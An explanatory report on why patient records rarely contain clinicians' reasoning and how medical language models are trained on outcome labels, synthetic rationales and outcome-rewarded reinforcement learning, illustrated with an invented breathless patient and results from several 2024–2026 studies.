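# The missing rationale problem: training medical models on patient records and synthetic reasoning

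## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Hospitals and clinics keep a digital file on each patient, called the electronic health record (EHR). It includes laboratory tests, medications, diagnoses, procedures and clinical notes (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *EHR-R1*). Developers use large collections of these records to train large language models, which are programs that learn from text to produce text. Clinicians record what they found, ordered and diagnosed, and what happened next, but much less often why they made their decisions. A model that is supposed to explain its conclusions therefore has few explanations to learn from. The term "missing rationale problem" describes this shortage here, though it is not an established name. A rationale is a written account of the steps that lead from a patient's findings to a conclusion. Developers either train on the recorded results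 alone or have another language model write the missing rationales.

The benchmarks used to test medical models have a similar gap. Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, a benchmark of emergency-room cases, observe that most earlier benchmarks measure the "what" of clinical decisions (tests, diagnoses, treatments) and largely neglect the "why". They treat clinical reasoning as a process in which a physician starts with several candidate diagnoses and judges each more or less probable as evidence comes in. A finished record usually holds the evidence and the last diagnosis, but little about how the physician's judgments changed along the way.

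### An invented patient

A fictional 68-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness. Her electronic health record (EHR) shows a heart rate of 112 beats a minute, 26 breaths a minute and an oxygen saturation of 89%. Her D-dimer, a protein fragment released when the body breaks down a clot, is 1,450 μg/L. Her NT-proBNP, a blood marker that rises when the heart is under strain, is 4,200 ng/L. The record then lists an order for a CT scan of the lung arteries, a radiologist's report of no clot and, at discharge, the code I50.9, which stands for heart failure of unspecified type. No entry states why her doctor suspected a clot in the lungs (a pulmonary embolism) or what ruled it out.

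A physician reading this file can guess why the doctor ordered the scan. The American College of Cardiology's *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline* (2026), a summary of new US guidance, recommends a D-dimer blood test when the doctor puts the chance of a clot below 50%, followed by a scan if the result is high. When the doctor thinks a clot is more likely than that, it recommends going straight to the scan. *Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism* (Righini, Robert-Ebadi and Le Gal, 2024) gives 500 μg/L as the standard cut-off, and this patient's value is nearly three times that. The doctor may have thought a clot unlikely, ordered the blood test to rule it out, and had to scan because the result was high. The file fits equally well with a doctor who suspected a clot from the start, perhaps after hearing about a long flight,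 and would have scanned her whatever the blood test showed.

Even the formal tools used in this work-up include judgements that laboratory systems do not record. The Wells score, a checklist for estimating the probability of a pulmonary embolism, includes heart rate, recent surgery and cancer, but also whether the doctor considers a clot the most likely diagnosis. Saito, Tateishi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* that this last item is subjective and may vary between doctors.

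The negative scan does not help much either. *Safety of Age-Adjusted D-dimer in Patients Aged ≥50 Years* cites UK audits in which often fewer than 20% of such scans found a clot, so a clear scan is the usual result and hardly distinguishes a strong suspicion from a weak one. CT is the standard test for ruling out a clot, and the report very probably did rule one out, but it did not establish heart failure. The reader again has to work out what did.

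### Three training examples from one record

To train a model on this record, a developer needs an input and a target, the text the model should learn to produce. The simplest target is an outcome label, a recorded fact used as the training answer, such as a diagnosis code, a death or a readmission. Here it is the discharge code. The developer first has to remove the answer from the input, which can be laborious with free text. For *DiReCT*, a collection of clinical notes with physicians' explanations, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) deleted by hand every description that revealed the diagnosis. The table shows three possible targets for the same remaining record, all with invented wording.

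| Training example | Target text |
|---|---|
| Record to label | Diagnosis: heart failure. |
| Record to synthetic rationale and label | Sudden breathlessness with low oxygen and a raised D-dimer made a lung clot possible. The CT scan found no clot. The high NT-proBNP points to strain on the heart. Diagnosis: heart failure. |
| Record to clinician-written rationale and label | The onset was sudden and her left calf looked swollen, so I wanted a scan whatever the D-dimer showed. With the scan clear, the NT-proBNP made heart failure the best explanation. Diagnosis: heart failure. |

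A synthetic rationale is one that a language model writes for use as training data. Often the model has seen the correct answer first, in which case the rationale is called label-conditioned. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, write it as R(X, y), where X is the patient record and y is the label, so the explanation depends on the label it is meant to lead up to. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosis from the information available at admission, describes its own label-conditioned rationales as post-hoc explanations of known labels, not true reasoning traces. Its developers requested rationales only where the admission evidence at least partly supported the diagnosis.

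Having clinicians write the missing rationales is expensive, and rationales written later may be no closer to the original thinking. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of medical reasoning models, calls the annotation of detailed reasoning chains costly and time-consuming. In DiReCT, nine physicians annotated 511 hospital notes, marking the observations that supported each diagnosis and explaining the connection, and three senior experts checked the results. But the annotators worked backwards from the discharge diagnosis, and where a note held too little to support it, they had instructions to add plausible observations. Their explanations are therefore expert reconstructions rather than the treating doctors' own memories of the cases.

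Two experts might also reconstruct different reasoning for the same case. Mehandru and colleagues had two emergency physicians independently score, on a five-point scale, how far each new piece of evidence should raise or lower the likelihood of a diagnosis. The two gave exactly the same score 52.6% of the time. Their rankings of the final diagnoses agreed better, with a correlation of 0.766. Two doctors assessing the invented patient might likewise both conclude heart failure but disagree about how much the D-dimer should have concerned them. Su and colleagues note that in their own prediction task, an outcome label does not define a unique explanation for the patient.

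### How a model learns from these examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which a model learns to reproduce given target texts. The model reads the record X and assigns a probability to each successive piece of the target, given the pieces before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid X, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the piece of text at position t. In this standard form every piece counts equally. The synthetic example in the table has 29 words of explanation and three of diagnosis, so most of the training signal rewards the model for wording the explanation as the writer did. Nothing in the formula checks whether the explanation is right.

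Reinforcement learning does not need a target text. The model writes its own answer, a scoring rule assigns a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on the final answer. An attempt at the invented case that ends in "heart failure" gets 1 and an attempt that ends in "pulmonary embolism" gets 0, regardless of the reasoning before it. Process supervision also scores the intermediate steps, which requires a person or an automated scorer that can recognize a good step.

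Developers commonly combine the two methods. Liao and colleagues trained their models first on a large body of EHR examples without reasoning, then on about 300,000 cases with reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and finally with reinforcement learning. A model trained this way produces a reasoning trace (a rationale written by a model) before its answer.

### How to read ROC-AUC

Many of the experiments on this subject report their results as ROC-AUC, also written AUROC. It is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Su and colleagues define it as

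$$\Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-),$$

where S⁺ is the score of a patient with the outcome and S⁻ that of a patient without it; a tie counts half. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.8 and 0.4 to two patients who turn out to have heart failure, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two who do not. That makes four pairs. The model ranks three of them correctly and gets one wrong (0.4 against 0.6), so its ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

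Two scores that doctors already use provide reference points for this measure, which cardiologists call the C-statistic. Saito and colleagues report 0.63 for HAS-BLED, which estimates the risk of major bleeding in patients with an irregular heart rhythm, and 0.81 for EuroSCORE II, which estimates the risk of death around heart surgery. A language model does not naturally output a risk score, so Liao and colleagues ask it a yes-or-no question and convert the weights it gives to "yes" and "no" into a probability.

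ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model could double its estimate of everyone's risk and keep the same value. ROC-AUC also doesn't measure the quality of a rationale, so a model that scores highly may explain its predictions well, badly or not at all.

### Validity, grounding and faithfulness

A rationale can fail in several ways that are easy to confuse. It lacks medical validity if any step is medically wrong or the steps don't follow from one another. It lacks record grounding if it states a patient fact that doesn't appear in that patient's record.

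One rationale for the invented patient might read: "She had gained weight and was waking at night short of breath, which suggests fluid retention. The CT scan excluded a clot. Heart failure is the likely cause." The medical reasoning is sound, but neither the weight gain nor the night waking is in the record, so the rationale is valid but ungrounded. Another might read: "Her D-dimer was 1,450 μg/L, which rules out a lung clot. The breathlessness must therefore come from the heart." This rationale is grounded, because the number is in the record, but it is invalid, because a normal D-dimer makes a clot unlikely and a high one calls for a scan. Both rationales end in the recorded diagnosis, so an outcome reward would give both the full reward.

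A rationale can be true without being grounded. The doctor in the table remembers a swollen calf, but nobody recorded the swelling in the file. Even if she remembers correctly, her rationale fails the grounding test. A model that learns to reproduce her rationale is learning to assert something it could not have found in its input.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that identifying relevant facts and applying medical rules to them are separate skills. Ten models received complete Chinese-language laboratory reports from real patients, without a statement of the clinical problem. On average, they earned 0.770 of the available points for identifying the relevant clinical information and 0.165 for matching it to the applicable medical rule. The gap is large, though the second figure probably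 overstates the weakness because the models also had to name a supporting source to earn those points.

Faithfulness concerns the model rather than the patient. It is the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the process that produced the output, a definition that *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) takes from the computer scientists Jacovi and Goldberg. The synthetic rationale in the table is valid enough and fully grounded. But suppose a model writes it after learning that the heart failure code tends to follow a high NT-proBNP at this age, and would have given the same diagnosis if the scan had shown a large clot. The sentence about the scan would then have played no part in the diagnosis, and rereading the rationale would not reveal this.

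One has to intervene instead, for instance by changing the CT report to positive and rerunning the model. If the diagnosis stays the same, the cited scan result seems not to have influenced it. If the diagnosis changes, the result had some influence, but Jiang and colleagues caution that this does not by itself prove the original explanation faithful.

Published work does not use these words consistently. Su and colleagues call rationales "faithfully grounded" when they stick to the record, which this report calls grounding. Wang and colleagues measure "faithfulness" as agreement with the physicians' annotations. Liao and colleagues hired experts to rate how completely the reasoning supported the label, but a high rating does not show whether the reasoning is faithful.

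### Why the gap matters

Clinicians read a rationale as grounds for trusting the answer that comes with it. *EarlyDx* assumes that clinicians must be able to audit a prediction to trust it, and that a rationale lets them do so by tying the diagnosis to a particular laboratory value or image. Medical teachers have long relied on students' written reasoning in a similar way. Jiang and colleagues note that the instruments for grading this reasoning generally assume that it is a meaningful account of how the student thought. That assumption needs to be tested separately for language models.

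Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, warn that a model which reaches the right diagnosis by pattern matching can fail without warning when a presentation is unusual or data are missing. For example, a pulmonary embolism can also put serious strain on the heart, so a second breathless 68-year-old with a clot might have the same high NT-proBNP. If no one had ordered a scan yet, a model that had only learned to associate the marker with heart failure would diagnose heart failure again, and would explain the wrong diagnosis as fluently as it had explained the correct one.

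Training on rationales can make this worse if the model learns the style of an explanation but not its substance. *OpenMedReason* (2026), which concerns models that read medical images as well as text, raises the concern that fine-tuning on traces written entirely by language models may teach brittle reasoning. Su and colleagues saw a similar problem in a model they trained to write a rationale before predicting dementia. The model treated smoking or a high body mass index as sufficient evidence in people who did not develop the disease. They interpreted these errors as imitation of the "surface logic" of the training rationales. A clinical expert had rated a sample of those rationales highly for medical accuracy and fidelity to the record.

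## What patient records keep of clinical reasoning, and what they leave out

An electronic health record combines tables, forms and free text that different people produce for different purposes, and some of these formats have much more room for reasoning than others. Developers who train models on codes and laboratory values get almost no explanations, while doctors' notes provide some, though they are patchy and often hard to interpret.

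### What each part of the record can hold

A diagnosis code records a conclusion. The code I50.9 in the invented patient's file stands for heart failure, but the coding system has no field for the evidence, the doctor's confidence or the diagnoses the doctor rejected.

Laboratory tables record the evidence in its most exact form, with units and times. They also give a slight indication of the doctor's thinking, because someone had to choose each test. The D-dimer result, for example, suggests that someone had considered a clot. But a hospital may run the same set of tests on every breathless patient, and then the choice of tests reveals little about the doctor's thinking on this one. The table also doesn't show how much each result mattered to the doctor, such as whether the NT-proBNP mattered more than the D-dimer.

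Orders come closer to recording decisions. A request for a CT scan may include a short reason, such as "rule out PE", although the invented patient's does not. A sequence of orders can also show a plan changing. If her doctor had started a blood thinner before the scan and stopped it afterwards, a reader could infer that the doctor took the possibility of a clot seriously enough to treat it without waiting for the scan.

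Free-text notes have the most room for reasoning. Many follow the SOAP format, which Wang and colleagues describe in their DiReCT paper. The subjective section covers the patient's complaint and history, the objective section covers examinations and tests, the assessment gives the physician's analysis, and the plan sets out treatment and further investigations. Reasoning belongs mainly in the assessment. Suppose two doctors wrote admission notes for the invented patient. One writes, "Breathless, CT negative. Start furosemide" (a drug that removes excess fluid). The other writes, "Heart failure most likely given the NT-proBNP. CT excludes a clot. Pneumonia less likely without fever or cough." Both notes lead to the same treatment and the same code, but only the second includes reasoning that a model could learn from.

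Doctors write the discharge summary last, when they know the diagnosis or think they do. A summary that begins "admitted with acute heart failure" can leave out the hours the doctor spent looking for a clot. Hindsight can also affect much earlier notes. In *Quantitative Analysis of Diagnostic Reasoning Using Initial Electronic Medical Records*, Takeuchi, Okuhara and Hatakeyama (2025) analysed first-visit notes from a Japanese university hospital. Among patients with headaches, mentions of CT findings and of bleeding around the brain predicted a neurosurgical diagnosis. Among patients with dizziness, a mention of hospital admission predicted fainting rather than vertigo. They suspect reverse causality in both cases, meaning that the doctor may have used these words because the diagnosis was already taking shape. If so, a model that treats such a note as evidence gathered before the diagnosis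 is relying partly on the diagnosis itself.

### Why so much goes unwritten

Doctors rarely write notes to explain their thinking to a stranger. *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI* (Yi, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 39 physicians with four additional interviews, lists the other purposes of a note: supporting the patient's care, informing colleagues, satisfying billing and legal requirements, and supplying structured data for reuse. A full account of the doctor's hesitations may slow down a nurse who needs tonight's drug doses, and billing requires a diagnosis but not the earlier ones. One of the four interviewees, a second-year hospital resident, described notes as compressed by workflow and billing. In this account, doctors often keep much of the reasoning in their heads and write down the final interpretation or whatever a colleague needs to act on.

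Record software also lets doctors copy yesterday's note into today's and edit it. The line "possible PE, awaiting CT" can stay in the notes for days after the scan comes back clear. A reader can't tell whether the doctor still suspects a clot in the lung or forgot to delete the line.

Records are particularly likely to omit the diagnoses a doctor rejected. Takeuchi and colleagues found that terms doctors use to narrow down the possibilities, such as chest pain, breathlessness, irregular heartbeat and black stools, rarely appeared in their analysis. They suggest that specialists at a university hospital, who see many referred patients, may leave out what seems self-evident to them. If a note doesn't mention chest pain, the doctor may have asked and heard "no", or may never have asked. The method could also explain part of the shortage, since the researchers kept only words that were more common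 in one diagnostic group than in the other, which would have excluded questions doctors routinely asked everyone. The researchers still conclude that records may be better for teaching how to confirm a diagnosis than how to exclude one.

Some reasoning would be missing even if doctors had unlimited time to write. Yi and colleagues draw on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, that people can know more than they can put into words. On average, the physicians in their survey rated their reliance on intuition at 3.62 out of 5 and on explicit reasoning at 3.95. A senior lung and intensive-care physician described becoming worried about a patient from a combination of appearance, breathing effort and small changes in clinical course, before being able to say why. This physician also singled out findings because they broke the expected pattern, even when another value was more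 abnormal. A laboratory table shows the size of each abnormality but not what the doctor expected, so a model has to learn that from another source.

Doctors also learn from the absence of a change they expected. If the invented patient had received furosemide and felt no better the next morning, her doctor might have started to doubt the heart failure. The record would hold two similar sets of vital signs, but perhaps no note that the doctor had expected the second to differ. Yi and colleagues call this kind of inference "absence reasoning". It came up often in the interview with the second-year resident, who described missing improvements and missing findings as prompts to reconsider a diagnosis.

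Reasoning of this kind often extends over several visits. The surveyed physicians rated the importance of earlier encounters at 4.46 out of 5, and a cardiology fellow said in an interview that understanding a patient often meant piecing together records from different hospitals' systems. A training example taken from a single admission may therefore lack the comparison that made a result worrying, even if the doctor recorded it elsewhere.

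Records are also starting to include AI-drafted notes. Of the 39 physicians, 16 used such notes at least sometimes. These users rated how well the notes matched their own reasoning at 2.54 out of 5. They rarely complained of plain factual errors and more often complained that the notes lost uncertainty and a sense of time. Two interviewees worried that the summaries seemed coherent but made open questions hard to see. Developers who assume that doctors wrote every note may already be training on AI-drafted text.

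### How often doctors write their reasoning down

The best measurement of this comes from medical education. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,397 admission notes by internal medicine residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, at New York University (NYU) and the University of Cincinnati. Clinicians rated the notes with part of Revised-IDEA, an existing rubric for giving trainees feedback on their written reasoning. One score, from 0 to 2, is for the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the patient's problem. A good list names specific diseases and makes clear which is more likely. A second score, on the same scale, is for how well the note explains the leading diagnosis and the alternatives.

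The study reports its results separately for two periods at each hospital. Added together, they come to:

| Score | Differential diagnosis | Explanation of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 301 notes (22%) | 215 notes (15%) |
| 1 | 386 notes (28%) | 521 notes (37%) |
| 2 | 710 notes (51%) | 660 notes (47%) |

The team counts only a score of 2 as high quality, so about 53% of the notes were not high quality on explanation and 49% were not on the differential. (One note has no explanation score.) The imagined note above that reads "CT negative, start furosemide" would score poorly on both.

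Scores differed widely between batches, which the totals don't show. At NYU, 16% of the notes from 2020 and 2021 received the lowest score for the differential, compared with 35% of those from late 2023. The amount of reasoning in a training set could therefore depend heavily on which notes a developer obtains. The ratings are reasonably consistent. On 76 NYU notes that two people scored, the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.83 for the differential and 0.77 for the explanation. Only one person rated most of the others.

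A high score means that the note presents an argument well. It doesn't show that the medicine is correct, or that the argument led to the decision, since a resident may write up a plan that a senior doctor has already chosen. Ordinary records also probably present reasoning less well than the notes in this sample. Residents know that supervisors will read their notes, and at admission the diagnosis is often still open and so worth discussing. An experienced specialist writing a third follow-up note has less reason to make an argument.

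Yi and colleagues studied the same question by asking physicians how much of their reasoning they consciously articulate and how much they document. The two answers averaged 3.21 out of 5. That score can't be read as a percentage of the reasoning, and it depends on doctors correctly remembering what they left out. The researchers acknowledge that people may rationalize past decisions when describing them. The score broadly agrees with the note ratings: doctors write down a good part of their reasoning but also leave out a good part.

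These findings give some support to the objection that patient records often do contain the rationale. Nearly half of the residents' notes earned full marks for explanation, and a large hospital produces enormous numbers of notes, so a developer might look for the good ones. Schaye and colleagues fine-tuned NYUTron, a language model that NYU had trained on 7.25 million clinical notes, to recognize notes with the top explanation score. The resulting classifier reached a ROC-AUC of 0.85 on new notes from NYU, and a similar classifier based on another model reached 0.75 at Cincinnati. The purpose was to give residents feedback, but the same method could be used to select training data.

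Takeuchi and colleagues provide further evidence that notes are informative. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to predict diagnoses from the words in a note and the patient's age and sex. It distinguished vertigo-type diagnoses from fainting with a ROC-AUC of 0.975 in 248 patients, and neurosurgical headaches from other headaches with a ROC-AUC of 0.916 in 616. The paper describes no separate group of test patients, so these figures may be too optimistic. More importantly, a word can predict a diagnosis without being part of an argument for it. "Tinnitus" (ringing in the ears) is evidence of an inner-ear problem. "Otorhinolaryngology", the name of the ear, nose and throat specialty, was also a strong predictor, but it more likely reflects what the doctor already suspected.

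The raters at NYU highlighted patient data and diagnoses in the notes, and separately highlighted the "linkage terms" that connect them. A note can be full of data but have very few links. Selecting well-argued notes for training would therefore be worthwhile and seems underused, but it would favour teaching hospitals and doctors who write well. It would also leave out patients whose doctors wrote little, and a model has to make predictions for them too.

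### What a recorded outcome can and cannot confirm

When a record omits the reasoning, developers can still train on what happened. But a diagnosis code records a doctor's conclusion, whether or not it was right. If the invented patient really had pneumonia and nobody noticed, her label would still be heart failure, and training would penalize a model for the correct answer. Takeuchi and colleagues used the physician's recorded diagnosis as their reference standard because they wanted to study reasoning, and they warn that the differences their model found may not matter for an accurate diagnosis.

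An order or a decision to admit shows what the staff did, which can depend on much besides the patient's illness. In ER-Reason, the ways an emergency visit can end include leaving against medical advice and leaving without telling anyone. Mehandru and colleagues add that bed availability, staffing and a hospital's own protocols can significantly influence decisions about where patients go next, and that their benchmark doesn't yet account for these factors. A model that learns to predict discharge may therefore partly be learning whether beds were available.

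Deaths and readmissions look more objective, but treatment affects them. Let Y(1) be what would happen to a patient with a given treatment and Y(0) what would happen without it. With T equal to 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, the outcome in the record is

$$Y = T\,Y(1) + (1 - T)\,Y(0).$$

Each patient contributes one of the two possible outcomes, and nobody ever observes the other. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

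Suppose that a severe form of an illness kills 30% of untreated patients and 10% of treated ones, while a mild form kills 12% of untreated patients. Doctors treat everyone with the severe form and no one with the mild form, so in the patient records, 10% of severe patients and 12% of mild patients die. A model trained on these records to predict death will correctly predict that severe patients do slightly better under current practice. If a hospital took that prediction as a reason to stop treating severe patients, their death rate would rise from 10% to 30%.

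Outcomes also depend on chance. In this example, treating the severe patients is clearly right, but one in ten of them still dies. The outcome label for such a death is the same as for one caused by a bad decision. Seeing the benefit of treatment requires comparing many similar patients.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argue that real treatment outcomes deserve much more attention. They define these as what happened to real patients, observed together with the treatment the patients had received. They argue that doctors spend years of residency watching the consequences of treatment, while language models learn about treatment mostly from publications, guidelines and exam questions. Among the general-purpose medical models they compared, the only ones trained on treatments paired with outcomes were relatively small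 and processed sequences of coded events instead of language.

Kaul and Khurshid find the same neglect of real outcomes in testing. An earlier systematic review had collected 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, of which 789 at least nominally concerned treatment. Kaul and Khurshid checked these and found that 702 used guidelines or human opinion as the correct answer. Only 16 were reusable benchmarks about treatment that used real outcomes.

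An example from Kaul and Khurshid shows what models might miss as a result. An 87-year-old woman had swollen ankles, a side effect of her heart drug diltiazem. She was taking furosemide for the swelling, which worsened her low potassium. Her physician replaced the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and treated her successfully. Given the same case, OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service that cites guidelines, recommended more furosemide. Kaul and Khurshid argue that guidelines don't cover such chains of side effects, because resolving them means going back over earlier decisions. The example illustrates the reasoning persuasively, but it is limited evidence about treatment, because it involves one patient and nobody knows how she would have done on more furosemide.

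To address this difficulty, they propose training models on long-term records of large numbers of patients and testing them by having them predict the results of randomized experiments. These experiments assign treatment by chance, so the sicker patients don't collect in one group as they do in the invented example. Where no experiment exists, researchers would estimate the effect from records held back from training. They concede that most databases of patient records are not ready for this and that trials mainly measure average effects. This is a much more careful use of outcomes than rewarding a model whenever its answer matches one patient's chart. It could teach a model which treatments work, but not why a particular doctor chose one for a particular patient.

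### Collecting the reasoning from clinicians

A more direct remedy is to ask clinicians to supply the reasoning, but doctors who explain a case for a dataset may well follow guidelines more closely than they do when treating patients. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a benchmark in which clinicians write criteria for grading a model's answers. They found that about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions rested directly on a passage from a guideline or similar document. Large studies of actual care have generally found that doctors' agreement with guidelines is only 55% to 60%. This gap is only suggestive, because the two percentages measure different things and some departures from guidelines are simply mistakes.

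For each of the 25 disease categories in DiReCT, Wang and colleagues turned published guidelines into a diagram that leads from a first suspicion to a specific diagnosis, with the findings required at each step. Annotators then matched text in the notes to these requirements. For example, a brief loss of vision in one eye supports only "suspected stroke", while a collection of blood in the brain supports the more specific "hemorrhagic stroke". Annotators marked an average of 8.5 such observations per note. The diagrams make the annotations consistent, which is valuable because doctors often differ. But the annotators followed only the path to the diagnosis they already knew, so the dataset contains little about why a doctor would reject the alternatives.

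The 511 notes come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care patients, and more than a third concern cardiology. Wang and colleagues chose them to cover every endpoint of the diagrams, so common and rare diagnoses do not appear in their natural proportions. They also included only notes with a single discharge diagnosis, so they would probably have left out the 87-year-old with heart failure, an irregular heartbeat, high blood pressure and a potassium deficiency.

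DiReCT also gives a rare estimate of how often a record lacks the evidence for its own diagnosis. The annotators had to add a missing observation to 73 of the 511 notes, or 14%. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, diagnosed 33% of these cases correctly from the original notes and 55% from the amended ones. Some of that gain may be artificial, since the annotators knew the diagnosis when they chose what to add. Even so, the gain suggests that a single unrecorded finding can determine whether a model can reach the diagnosis.

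ER-Reason comes closer to recording reasoning as it unfolds. The collection has 25,174 notes from 3,437 patients at one large academic medical centre, but the written reasoning covers only 194 cases. For each case, an emergency physician prepared a short scenario with three to five possible diagnoses, then introduced new evidence step by step. Mehandru and colleagues had two physicians score the evidence and a third settle their disagreements. Each of the 787 steps has a one-sentence rationale, which can count for or against a diagnosis. One rationale is that a fast heartbeat is a nonspecific sign that fever or dehydration can also cause.

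The researchers then tested how much these sentences help a model. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an OpenAI model that writes out reasoning before it answers, chose the correct final diagnosis in 70.1% of cases on its own. This rose to 85.6% when it also received the physician's rationale for the current step, and to 88.1% when the rationales for all earlier steps were added. All eight models tested improved. The rationales added no new facts about the patients, so they seem to carry information that the models did not extract from the evidence alone. Another possible explanation, which Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge, is that the rationales partly direct the model to the right diagnosis. In one, the physician calls pulmonary embolism "the least likely diagnosis", which is a strong hint in a list of five.

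The physicians built these cases from existing notes, so anything the treating doctor noticed but didn't write down is missing from the cases too. The format also lists the possible diagnoses, which a doctor in an emergency room would have to think of first. All the cases come from emergency care at a single hospital, which limits the range of patients.

DiReCT and ER-Reason together contain 705 cases with written reasoning. Liao and colleagues trained EHR-R1 on about 300,000 cases with reasoning written by a model, and this difference in scale largely explains why developers turn to synthetic rationales. MedCaseReasoning, which Wu and colleagues released in 2025, is a considerably larger collection of clinicians' reasoning than DiReCT or ER-Reason. It has 14,489 question-and-answer cases drawn from published case reports in PubMed Central, a public archive of journal articles. According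 to Mehandru and colleagues, it extracts chains of reasoning from the reports and tests whether a model mentions the right reasons, but not whether the model revises its conclusions appropriately as evidence arrives.

Case reports are a natural place to look for clinical reasoning, because doctors write them to explain a case to other doctors. But these doctors know how the case ended, so they can tidy the story, and they have little reason to write up an ordinary illness. Kaul and Khurshid discuss one report of a 28-year-old with a rare metabolic disorder who was admitted for pancreatitis nine times in a year and recovered on a drug approved for a different disease. Thousands of such reports would give a model many examples of careful reasoning, but it might also learn from them that a breathless 68-year-old with a high NT-proBNP probably has something more unusual than heart failure.

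## Training on recorded outcomes alone

Written clinical reasoning is scarce, but nearly every patient record includes an outcome that a program can compare with a model's answer. Developers use these outcomes either for label-only fine-tuning, in which the model learns to output the recorded answer directly, or for reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, in which the model writes its own reasoning before answering.

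### Learning to output the label

Label-only fine-tuning uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with a target only a few words long. Each training step on the invented patient's record makes "Diagnosis: heart failure" slightly more probable. Over thousands of patients, the model learns which features of a record tend to accompany which label, whether or not they are medical reasons for it. In the notes that Takeuchi and colleagues analysed, for example, the name of the ear, nose and throat specialty predicted vertigo, so a model could use that name to predict the label just as it would use a symptom.

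Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Better EHR Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B on recorded outcomes alone as a baseline for their own method. They balanced the training examples between patients with and without the outcome. Training raised the model's ROC-AUC for predicting deaths in hospital from 0.720 to 0.812 on records from Tongji Hospital in China and from 0.539 to 0.647 on MIMIC-IV. For readmission within 30 days, ROC-AUC fell from 0.578 to 0.519, barely better than guessing. Whether a patient returns may depend on care at home and other circumstances that the hospital doesn't measure.

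### Scoring only the answer

Fang and colleagues' own method builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm best known from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each case, the model writes a group of G traces, and a rule gives each trace a reward r based on its final answer. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each trace j:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

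Training makes traces with a positive advantage more likely and traces with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes these four traces for the invented patient:

| Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan found no clot. The high NT-proBNP points to strain on the heart. | Heart failure | 1 | +1 |
| A D-dimer of 1,450 μg/L rules out a clot, so the cause must be the heart. | Heart failure | 1 | +1 |
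| The raised D-dimer proves there is a clot, whatever the scan found. | Pulmonary embolism | 0 | −1 |
| The scan found no clot. The NT-proBNP suggests heart strain, but without an ultrasound of the heart the cause is uncertain. | Uncertain | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The second trace interprets the D-dimer result backwards, but training reinforces it as much as the first. Every word in a trace receives the trace's advantage, so the false statement about the D-dimer also becomes more likely. The fourth trace is medically careful, but training discourages it as much as the third. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical model trained with GRPO, acknowledges that the algorithm treats all paths to a correct answer as equivalent.

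A correct trace's advantage is also larger when fewer traces succeed. If only one of the four traces had been right, it would have received +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. This helps a model learn quickly from a hard case it has just managed to solve, but a lucky guess on a hard case is also reinforced more strongly than a well-reasoned answer on an easy one. If all four traces had failed, every reward would have equalled the mean, and the model would have learned nothing from the case.

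### EHRMind and the limits of a model's own knowledge

Lin, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a small model can learn from outcome rewards. Their method, EHRMind, starts from LLaMA-3-3B, an open model from Meta with about three billion parameters. They began with a pilot study on MedCalc, a set of questions that require a medical calculation from a patient note, such as a stroke risk score or the equivalent dose of a different steroid. The model wrote 12 traces for each training question, and each trace with a correct answer received the reward.

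The researchers compared this with fine-tuning on about 2,000 worked solutions, and with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of test questions each version answered correctly.

| Type of calculation | Untrained | Outcome reward only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 8.9 | 38.8 | 30.9 | 55.7 |
| Physical | 15.8 | 86.3 | 49.2 | 81.3 |
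| Date | 1.7 | 35.0 | 55.0 | 53.3 |
| Dosage conversion | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Risk | 7.9 | 19.6 | 26.3 | 22.1 |
| Severity | 8.8 | 7.5 | 16.3 | 18.8 |
| Diagnosis | 8.3 | 35.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| All questions | 9.7 | 41.3 | 37.8 | 52.0 |

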